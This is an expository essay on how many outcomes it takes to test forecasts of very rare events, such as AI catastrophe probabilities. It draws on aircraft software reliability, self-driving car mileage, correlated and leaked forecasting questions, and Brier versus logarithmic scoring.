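The Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO forecast a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2050, and its expert panel forecast 2%. Out of 150 independent copies of today's world, about nine would suffer a catastrophe by 2050 if AIRO is right, and about three if the panel is right. A tester could reject the 6% forecast if four or fewer worlds suffer one. This rule would wrongly reject the forecast 5% of the time if 6% is correct, and would reject it 82% of the time if 2% is correct. Testing the panel's 2% against an alternative of 6% takes about 130 worlds.

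The forecasts for 2030 are much harder to tell apart. AIRO gives 0.47% and the panel 0.3%, and distinguishing them would take about 8,000 worlds. Over that many worlds, AIRO's figure implies 38 catastrophes and the panel's 24. Part of the increase comes from the lower probabilities. If the two forecasts still differed by a factor of three, as they do for 2050, about 1,000 worlds would be enough at a stated probability of 0.3%. The rest comes from the smaller gap between the forecasts, which differ only by a factor of about 1.6.

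Even large disagreements need many worlds. Telling Opus 5's 1.5% for 2050 from GPT-6 Astra's 7.5% would still take between 70 and 85.

AIRO's forecast for the next 12 months can be tested against a new outcome every year. But detecting a tenfold understatement in a forecast of 0.01% a year would take 3,000 years, according to the table, even if the risk and the quality of the forecasts never changed. Supporting the claim "below 0.01% a year" would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

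*Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) describes how seismologists partly make up for having only one world to observe. They divide a region into cells, which can be as small as a tenth of a degree on each side, and forecast the chance of an earthquake in each cell, so a single five-year period resolves a question for every cell. Even with this much larger sample, the paper recommends a method that can declare no preference between two forecasts, because there may not be enough data to separate them. Seismologists' approach doesn't work for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, because such an event can't be divided into separate questions for each cell.

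### What one quiet period should change

A Bayesian observer does not have to wait for a test to reach its threshold. Such an observer starts with some degree of confidence in each forecaster and adjusts it after every outcome. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the outcome according to A / probability of the outcome according to B).

Suppose forecaster A gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in some period and forecaster B gives 0.1%. If no catastrophe happens, the odds that A is right rather than B are multiplied by 0.9 / 0.999, or about 0.90. An observer who thought A and B equally likely to be right should lower their confidence in A from 50% to 47%. The change is small, even though the forecasts differ by a factor of 100, because A also gave a 90% chance of no catastrophe.

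The table shows how confidence in A would change for three observers. The ten-period column assumes that each forecaster gives the same probability in every period and that the periods are independent.

| Initial confidence in A (10%) | After one quiet period | After ten quiet periods | After one period with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 76% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 47% | 26% | 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 4% | 92% |

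The first and last observers start 80 percentage points apart, and they are still 80 points apart after one quiet period and 72 after ten. What they believe still depends mostly on what they believed at the start. The middle observer would need 29 quiet periods before their confidence in A fell below 5%. A catastrophe would multiply the odds on A by 100 and bring all three observers close to agreement, but by then it would be too late for the forecast to serve its purpose.

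Observers learn even less from a quiet period when both probabilities are small. The odds that one forecast is right rather than the other change by a fraction roughly equal to the difference between the two probabilities. For 2030, AIRO's 0.47% and the panel's 0.3% differ by 0.17 percentage points. An observer who finds them equally credible today and sees no catastrophe by then should be 49.96% confident in AIRO's figure, down from 50%.

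Some observers can have better grounds than others for their initial confidence, such as knowledge of how AI systems work or of how people would respond to an emergency. But those grounds have to come from something other than the absence of a catastrophe.

### Aircraft software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced probabilities this small when computers took over critical tasks in aircraft. For some equipment, civil aviation rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defended such requirements as reasonable. Even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show in advance that software met the requirement.

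In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the wait would be 114 years. A single failure is also a poor basis for estimating a rate. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30 billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the system met the requirement.

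Butler and Finelli also considered faster testing, which can help if a program receives inputs slowly in normal use but a computer can test each one quickly. For a program that gets one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time is only 1.3 years. But a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip. In forecasting, an AI model can answer thousands of questions in a day, but the answers can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

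Another shortcut that fails is to track a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs and then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the fitted trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

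Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a program can introduce a new fault. To be confident that the repaired program is at least as reliable as the old one, engineers have to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. The same problem arises when a forecaster changes methods after a bad miss. The new method may well be better, but the old record isn't direct evidence about it.

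Their Bayesian analysis makes the role of prior belief explicit. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

[ (*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*) ]^*a*,

where *a* and *b* describe what the observer believed before the test. For an observer who starts from a particular kind of complete ignorance, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the formula becomes *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer should give even odds that the program will last another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would first have to see a billion.

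An observer with a stronger starting belief needs less testing, but only because the conclusion rests more on that belief. With *a* = 1, the value of *b* is the number of hours for which the observer would have given even odds of no failure before any test. Someone who can test for 1,000 hours and wants to end up with even odds of no failure in a million hours must start with *b* = 999,000, so the test raises the figure by only about 0.1%.

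Littlewood and Strigini use a related formula for a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the method's success rate, the chance that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). If we count years without an AI catastrophe as successes, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is 1 / (*n* + 2). This observer would reach AIRO's 0.01% only after 9,998 years without a catastrophe. The formula gives a poor forecast because it ignores everything known about AI except that no catastrophe has happened. But it shows that nearly all the support for AIRO's figure has to come from the models' reasoning about how a catastrophe could occur and what would prevent it, rather than from the historical record.

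Looking back after nearly two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged their basic message "still valid", although cheaper and faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the results can recognize a failure. The lowest failure rate a tester can establish depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

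Reliability requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain was allowed one failure in 10 million demands, while a proposed later reactor was allowed one in a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

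### Test miles for self-driving cars

Some of the evidence on self-driving cars that was missing ten years ago now exists. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

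Kalra and Paddock's other targets take much more driving. They calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% means observing (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Estimating a probability of 0.1% with the same precision would require about 96,000 forecasting questions. If self-driving cars were 20% safer than people, showing the difference would take 5 billion miles with 50% power and 11 billion with 80% power. The fleet of 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles.

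At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety. At the death rate of human drivers, 0.1 deaths would be expected over that distance.

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three instead of 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile in its own analysis of about 50 million miles, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than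 human drivers'.

This is strong evidence, and it came much sooner than one might expect from Kalra and Paddock's largest numbers. This is partly because of the distance driven, but also because crashes with serious injuries are far more common than deaths and the measured improvement is about 95%, not 20%. Human drivers have 0.21 such crashes per million miles, so a reduction this large would probably have become statistically significant after about 14 million miles, over which human drivers would be expected to have three.

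Deaths alone are still hard to assess. With data covering 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo said it had not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. The national death rate used by Kalra and Paddock implies about 2.4 deaths over that distance, so cars no safer than human drivers would still have had a 9% chance of causing none. The 271.3 million miles reached in June correspond to about three expected deaths, roughly the point at which a record with no deaths would become significant. If Waymo's cars cause only a tenth as many deaths as human drivers, the table's 4.7 expected events correspond to about 435 million miles. At the more than 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in June, it would reach that distance in 2027.

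## Dependent questions and attempts to enlarge the record

The rule of three and the question counts derived from the Poisson distribution assume that outcomes are independent. Questions about AI often have related outcomes, since one unexpectedly capable model can change chip sales, hiring and the number of cyberattacks in the same year. A record of 3,000 such questions may therefore provide no more evidence than 100 independent ones. This matters because AI systems can now write and answer questions by the thousand.

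### Effective sample size

The effective sample size of a record is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the dependent ones in it. Suppose every pair of outcomes has the same correlation *r*, which is 0 for independent outcomes and 1 for outcomes that always match. Then *n* questions have an

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from the variance of the observed frequency, which for independent questions with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, which has the same effect as dividing the number of questions by that factor.

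With *r* = 0.01, 3,000 questions count as about 97 independent questions (3,000 / 30.99). The first 300 count as about 75, so the other 2,700 add only about 22. The effective sample size can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 100 here, however many questions are added.

Even a correlation of 0.01 is strong for rare events. If two events each have a probability of 0.1% and their correlation is 0.01, then given that one happens, the probability of the other is about 1.1%, eleven times as high.

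The formula works best when a record contains many events. With few or none it can mislead, because the same correlation can arise in different ways. Three thousand independent questions at 0.1% have a 5% chance of producing no event. If the questions are correlated with *r* = 0.01, the formula treats them as equivalent to 97 independent ones, which would have a 91% chance of producing none. But if the correlation comes from a shock that occurs in one period out of 100 and raises every probability from about 0.07% to 3.2%, the chance of no event is 13%. If all the questions instead share a rate that is almost zero in most periods and high in a few (a beta distribution with the same average and correlation), the chance is 71%.

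When events are this scarce, a tester should model the shared shock directly:

chance of no event = average, over all possible shocks, of (1 − rate under that shock)ⁿ.

*Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) does this for loans to borrowers who almost never default. In its model, a borrower's financial health depends partly on a factor common to all borrowers, such as the state of the economy, and partly on the borrower's own luck. If 700 independent borrowers have no defaults, the 95% upper bound on the default rate is 0.43%, which matches the rule of three. With a correlation of 12% in financial health, the bound rises to 1.45%, about what 200 independent borrowers would support. The simple formula would be too pessimistic. At a default rate of 1.45%, the model implies a correlation of about 0.015 between the defaults themselves, so the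 formula would count the 700 borrowers as about 60 independent ones.

Software engineers have found that their estimates of reliability depend heavily on the assumption that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a program that has passed 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, an assessor can be 99% confident that the program fails fewer than 3.7 times in 100,000 uses. A slightly stronger belief that the tests are positively correlated can raise that bound by orders of magnitude. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes an extreme case in which a program that fails more than once in 10,000 uses can still have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are. This could happen if all the tests are too easy, or if the software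 that checks the results misses failures.

### Why AI questions move together

Questions that are open at the same time are exposed to the same surprises. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting American policy in 2025 from September 2024, when many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain has roughly an even chance of an excellent score, and so a better chance of finishing first than a calibrated rival. Adding more questions about 2025 would not fix this, because they would depend on the same election.

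For questions about AI, the shared factor is the pace of progress, as the election was in the earlier example. If forecasters all underestimate it, they will be wrong in the same direction on benchmarks, investment and misuse. Many questions about progress also depend on the same measurements. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited 71 measurements of AI progress and its effects and found that 52 came from one programme, in which the research group METR estimates how long a task AI systems can complete. Costa calculates that the sources were so concentrated that they were equivalent to 1.85 equally represented ones. A flaw in METR's method could therefore distort the answers to dozens of questions at once.

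Some questions overlap by definition. A catastrophe by 2030 would resolve both the 2030 question and the 2050 question. If AIRO's forecasts are right, including 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, the correlation between those two outcomes is 0.27, and the correlation between the 2050 and 2100 outcomes is 0.67. Asking separately about 2031–2050 removes the overlap, but a shock that lasts into the later period could still affect both outcomes.

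Benchmarks also count overlapping questions separately. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) has forecasters predict a statistic's value at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, and scores each date as a separate forecast. Human forecasters received 200 questions, so the superforecasters' 578 resolved questions probably include many that differ only in their date.

Repeating a forecast adds even less. If AIRO restated its 12-month forecast of 0.01% every week for ten years, it would make about 520 forecasts, but only ten would cover separate periods, because each 12-month period would share all but one week with the next. Those ten periods would have 0.001 expected events in total, whereas adding up all 520 forecasts would give 0.052. Christoffersen's test for clusters of bank losses avoids this problem because each daily forecast covers a different day.

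### Ensembles that share errors

Asking several models the same question does not produce more outcomes. It can still improve the forecast, provided that the models make different mistakes.

Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. However, Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. If one forecaster answered 30% to every question and another always answered 40%, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they had reached those numbers independently. The 0.77 figure therefore overstates how similar the models' reasoning is.

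*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from a numerical task, comparing 15 models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 after adjustments for extreme values and for the tendency of errors to vary with the size of the answer. At a correlation of 0.65, 15 models count as about 1.5 independent models, and four models, the number in AIRO's ensemble, count as about 1.4. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average, so averaging them reduces random noise but not the model's typical error.

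AIRO chooses its models by general capability, and the first four came from two developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, as did models from the same developer. On the estimation task, however, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than other models.

A less accurate model can therefore be the most useful addition. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used 113 questions to search for the best way to combine five forecasts from a pool of five models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but excluding it lowered the best achievable score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points. The experiment kept all combined forecasts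 between 5% and 95%, so it provides no evidence about whether diversity helps when forecasting probabilities around 0.1%.

AIRO's models sometimes give different forecasts, as they do for 2050. But if all four gave 0.01%, that would support the figure much less than the same forecast from four independent experts would.

### Questions written by machines

AI systems can write forecasting questions and find out the answers, which removes one bottleneck. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company forecasts as starting points. The agents drafted 14,073 questions, and 1,499 remained after filtering for quality, ambiguity and duplication. If each question covered an event with a probability of 0.1%, about six sets of this size would provide the 9.1 expected events needed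 to detect a doubled rate, as long as the outcomes were independent.

The questions in this set were much less extreme, and 29% of the events happened. The pipeline's designers wanted questions where better research would improve the forecast, so they avoided events that were almost certain or almost impossible. They had planned to discard forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. Even if the set had included another 100 questions with a probability of 0.5% each, the expected number of events among them would have been only 0.5.

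The set also covers just 11 weeks. It contains 121 questions about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 about oversight of Iran's nuclear programme. In a sample of question pairs on the same topic, an AI model rated 70% as completely different, but it compared only their content, so one ceasefire could still decide many differently worded questions.

A generator designed for rare events would also make mistakes about what happened. A human expert checked 100 of the automatic resolutions and found four errors. One "yes" should have been a "no", one "no" should have been a "yes", and two questions should have been cancelled. If one question in 100 wrongly resolves to "yes", a set of 3,000 questions that each have a 0.1% chance of a "yes" will contain about three real events and 30 false ones. Manual resolution took 13 minutes per question on average, so people could check all 33 in about seven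 hours. Finding events that the system missed would mean checking the other 2,967, which would take more than 600 hours. Missed events are less of a worry for disasters that would make headlines than for obscure administrative decisions.

Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective size of a panel of AI judges also has an upper limit when their errors are positively correlated. In the pipeline, three copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and on their own they would not have cancelled any. All five cancellations came from Opus 4.5, which the pipeline used only when the three copies disagreed.

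Questions can also be multiplied by combining them. ForecastBench's original bank of 5,948 questions yields about 5.7 million pairs, and the probability that both events in a pair happen can be very small. Suppose 100 independent events each have a probability of 3%. They form 4,950 pairs, each with a probability of 0.09%, so the expected number of joint events is 4.5. If the pairs were independent, the chance of seeing no joint event would be 1%. The real chance is about 20%, because no pair can come true unless at least two of the original events happen. The pairs test whether a forecaster understands how events are related, but they add no new outcomes.

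### Questions about the past

History contains many more rare events than the next few months will. Past questions also let us test the current model immediately, as banks do with their risk models. The danger is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster through training data, search results or the choice of questions.

Search engines' date filters do not prevent later information from leaking in. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for pages published before each of 393 questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. On 93 questions with such a page, a model given only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every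 time. Its score improved to 0.108 when it was given pages with major leaks.

Some leaks came from updated pages and others from links to newer articles. For rare events, a page can reveal the answer just as well by not mentioning the event. The search for a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024 returned a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war. A model that reads this timeline can confidently give a very low probability without judging the risk.

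Training data are harder to check for leaks than search results. A common method compares a model's scores before and after the date its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied the same kind of comparison to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their training data ended. Four of the five still appeared to have leaks, because models legitimately know more about events close to that date.

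Zhang and Stadie describe a partly leaked forecast as a mixture:

leaked forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome,

where *w* is the weight of the leaked information. The Brier penalty falls by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*), so even *w* = 0.3 removes 51% of it. Most of the gain comes from surprising events, which are also the events that matter most in a test of small probabilities.

Suppose an event happened that a model would have given 1% without leaked information. With *w* = 0.3, the forecast becomes 30.7%, so the event is no longer counted among the 1% forecasts. Now take 1,000 questions to which a model would give 1% without leaked information, although the true rate is 3%, so about 30 events happen. If traces of 20 of them have leaked, those 20 forecasts move to higher groups. The remaining 980 questions contain about ten events, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated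 at 1% even though it understates the risk by a factor of three.

Spiro's check for leaks would not catch this. It flags questions on which all three models were correct and gave a probability below 5% or above 95%, as they did on 27% of the 568 questions. An honest forecaster would usually give a rare event a probability below 5% and be correct, so the check would mostly flag good forecasts.

The choice of past questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues point to a dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024, which could include "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?". The answer has to be yes, because a "no" could not be final until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way. Questions written from old news reports have a similar bias, since newspapers seldom report disasters that didn't happen. A forecast of 0.1%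 would look far too low on such a list, even if it was right for all the events that someone could have asked about beforehand.

Testers can avoid some of these problems by archiving web pages before the outcomes are known and using only questions for which either answer could already be final. Zhang and Stadie estimate leakage by looking for a sudden change in accuracy at the date a model's training data ends, or by comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. They found no significant leakage at the tested dates in five models that the usual comparison would have flagged. But their methods correct an average score and cannot restore the missing events to the 1% group.

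The safest test uses questions that are still open. The investment firm Bridgewater tested the system described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) this way, using live prediction markets. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet, but the tester again has to wait for new outcomes.

### Many small regions or periods

Forecasters of AI harms could get more outcomes by asking about each country and month separately, much as seismologists do with cells on a map. ForecastBench created 3,150 questions, more than half of its original bank, by applying templates to a database of conflicts and protests. One example is whether protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%.

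Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance that an AI failure will kill at least ten people in a given country in a given month. The same forecast for each of 200 countries over five years makes 12,000 questions and 12 expected events. Asking about days instead of months would multiply the number of questions by about 30 but divide each probability by the same factor, so the expected number of events would still be 12. Only adding countries or years, or asking about a less severe kind of event, would increase that number.

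The countries are not independent either, since many use the same AI models. If outcomes in different countries have a correlation of 0.05 within a month and different months are independent, the effective sample size is 12,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.05), or about 1,100. An event in one country would on average come with about ten others in the same month, so the 12 expected events amount to roughly one independent episode. A flaw that persists for several months would reduce the evidence further.

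The tester also has to fix the list of countries and the definition of an event in advance. A tester who chooses them to fit known incidents will count too many events. Adding countries where hardly anyone uses AI increases the number of questions but adds almost no expected events.

### How to report a record

Anyone who publishes a track record should state the number of separate questions, the expected number of events in each range of stated probabilities, which questions are clustered because they share a cause or period, and the effective sample size. Questions that differ only in their deadline belong in the same cluster, as do repeated forecasts on the same question. Records of rare events contain too few events to estimate *r*, the correlation between outcomes in a cluster, well, so the report should give the effective sample size for several plausible values of *r*.

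For the 12,000 questions about countries and months, the report could look like this. The last column is based on the number of expected events needed for 80% power and is only a rough guide when few events are expected.

| Correlation within each of the 60 months | Effective sample size | Effective expected events | Smallest understatement the record can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12 | Twofold |
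| 0.01 | about 4,000 | 4.0 | Threefold |
| 0.05 | about 1,100 | 1.1 | Between threefold and tenfold |

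## What scores can and cannot detect among small probabilities

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts, and more than 96% of them were correct. But critics soon noticed that someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time (Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). Finley still had skill, since 28 of his 100 tornado warnings came true, about 15 times as many as chance would have produced.

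A useful score for rare events has to do more than count correct answers. The Brier and logarithmic scores take the stated probability into account, but they can rank two small probabilities differently. When few events have happened, using a different score adds very little evidence.

### Brier and logarithmic scores when the truth is 0.1%

Suppose each event on a long list has a true probability *q* of 0.1%. A forecast of *p* then has an average Brier penalty (*p* − *q*)² higher than a forecast of *q*. For a forecast of zero, the difference is *q*², or one millionth. Any forecast above 0.2% is further from *q* than zero is, so it gets a worse average Brier score than zero does.

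For the logarithmic score, the excess is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

As *p* approaches zero, the first term grows without limit. The table shows the average excess penalty added up over a million questions.

| Forecast (truth: 0.1%) | Excess Brier penalty | Excess logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unlimited |
| One in a billion | 1 | 12,816 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 1,403 |
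| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25% | 2.25 | 585 |
| 1% | 81 | 6,738 |

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, compares forecasts of zero and 0.25% to argue that meteorologists should abandon the Brier score. Jewson considers 0.25% a reasonable attempt at a very small probability and zero a failure, yet zero gets the better Brier score. The differences in score are also tiny. Over a million questions, each with a true probability of 0.1%, the perfect forecast has a total Brier penalty of about 999, and always forecasting zero raises that penalty by only 0.1%.

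The logarithmic score can penalize a forecast that is too high more than one that is too low. If the true probability is one in a thousand, a forecast ten times too high adds almost five times as much to the average penalty as one ten times too low. A forecast of one in a billion, which is a million times too low, does about as badly on average as a forecast of 1.65%. Among forecasts that are too low, only a forecast of exactly zero can receive an unlimited penalty.

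The Brier and logarithmic scores rank forecasts differently because they suit different decisions. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, point out that every decision based on a forecast generates its own proper scoring rule. Suppose a precaution would prevent $1 million of damage that has a 0.1% chance of happening. It is worth buying if it costs less than $1,000. Someone who believes the chance is zero would refuse it even at $100, while someone who believes it is 0.25% would pay $2,000, which is at least $1,000 too much. If precautions at every price up to $1 million were equally common, the second person would lose 2.25 times as much on average as the first, which is the ratio of their Brier penalties. The logarithmic score gives much more weight to cheap precautions, all of which someone who believes the chance is zero would refuse.

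Despite Jewson's objection, the Brier score doesn't reward lying, since it and the logarithmic score are both proper. But testers usually have to choose between forecasts that are all somewhat wrong, and then the choice of score matters. Serafini and colleagues illustrate this with a map of earthquake probabilities for Italy, which they treat as the truth. Forecasts a thousand times too low beat forecasts four times too high under the Brier score but lose to them under the logarithmic score. Serafini and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score for cases where overconfidence could put lives at risk, which would include AI catastrophe. But if a single event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of zero, their average logarithmic score becomes infinitely bad permanently, no matter how good their other forecasts were.

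### Ten thousand questions without a verdict

Serafini and colleagues also calculated how often one can choose between two forecasts using proper scores. They considered 10,000 map cells, each with the same chance of an earthquake. One forecaster gives every cell a 1 in 1,000 chance and expects about 10 earthquakes in total, while the other gives every cell a 1 in 3,000 chance and expects about 3.3. They choose a forecast only if a 95% confidence interval for the average difference in scores excludes zero.

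| True rate | Score | Right verdict | No verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Brier | 20.8% | 79.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Logarithmic | 30.3% | 69.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 3,000 | Either | 15.5% | 84.5% | under 0.1% |

Even with 10,000 resolved questions and forecasts that differ by a factor of three, the usual result is no verdict.

A cleverer score would not help, because each forecaster gives the same probability to every cell. An earthquake in any cell changes the difference between their scores by the same amount, and so does every cell without one. If *X* of *N* cells have an earthquake, then

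average difference = *d*₀ + (*X*/*N*)(*d*₁ − *d*₀),

where *d*₀ is the difference in a quiet cell and *d*₁ the difference in a cell with an earthquake. Everything except *X* is known before the test begins. Statisticians call *X* a sufficient statistic, which means that the rest of the record contains no further information about the quantity of interest. Another score can only move the point at which the two forecasters tie. That point is 6.67 earthquakes for the Brier score and 6.07 for the logarithmic score, so with either score the first forecaster is ahead after seven earthquakes and the second after six.

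The result is also inconclusive partly because the method is cautious. If a tester knew that one of the two forecasts was exactly right, choosing the one with the better score would be correct 87% of the time when the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and 95% of the time when it is 1 in 3,000. The confidence interval is wider because it allows for both forecasts being wrong. This caution is reasonable for AI catastrophe, since nobody knows that either AIRO or the expert panel has the right number.

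Improper scores can yield a winner more often, but it may be the wrong forecast. Some earthquake studies ranked forecasts by their winnings in an imaginary betting pool against a reference forecast. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the reference forecast is 5 in 1,000. On average, the correct forecast then wins 1.34 units per 1,000 cells, a forecast of 1 in 3,000 wins 1.46, and a forecast of zero wins 1.50. In the 10,000-cell example, when 1 in 1,000 is correct, this method chooses the lower forecast 33% of the time and almost never chooses the correct one. Because the reference is too high, any lower forecast wins a little in nearly every cell, and earthquakes are too rare for the losses to cancel those gains.

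### The forecaster's dilemma

Often, people ask how good a forecast was only after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter, after a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Serafini and colleagues chose 0.1% as their example because it was comparable to the estimated probability, in the days before the disaster, of a large earthquake in the area. One earthquake does not refute such an estimate, since an earthquake should follow about one in a thousand estimates of 0.1%.

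*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows what happens when evaluators look only at disasters. Suppose 10,000 regions each have a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and ten have one. In those ten regions, a forecaster who said 0.1% everywhere has a Brier penalty of 0.998, and one who said 100% everywhere has a perfect score of zero. Over all 10,000 regions, their average penalties are 0.001 and 0.999. The dilemma is that honest forecasters will look less competent after a disaster than those who always predict one.

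The problem also affects forecasts of quantities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, each the sum of a predictable and an unpredictable part. One forecaster knew the predictable part, and another knew only the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it. The table shows their average squared errors.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Outcomes above 1.64 (about the highest 5%) |
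|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Knows the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. This ranking doesn't reverse when outcomes are highly predictable, because the well-informed forecaster can also predict the extremes. But AI catastrophe is hard to predict, so a reversal is a real risk.

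One remedy is to group questions by forecast instead of by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates this with supermarket sales. Even if the forecasts were perfect, every product that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast that was too high, because nobody predicts negative sales. A fair evaluation takes all the products forecast to sell two and checks whether they sold two on average. For catastrophes, this is the ordinary calibration check of whether about 0.1% of the events given a 0.1% chance happened.

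Another remedy is a proper score that emphasizes extreme outcomes but still counts ordinary ones. Lerch and colleagues tried one that averages Brier scores for the questions "will the outcome exceed 1.64?", "will it exceed 1.65?" and so on. Under this score, the extremist's penalty was 0.575, compared with 0.018 for the best-informed forecaster and 0.019 for the forecaster who knew only the long-run average.

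Such scores remove the reward for always predicting disaster, but they don't make rare events more informative. Neyman and Pearson proved that when two forecasts are fully specified and one is true, no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than one based on the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the record is under one forecast than under the other, and its logarithm is the difference between the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores. Consistent with this, Lerch and colleagues found that for very extreme thresholds, tests using the ordinary logarithmic score had much more power than tests using scores that emphasized the tail.

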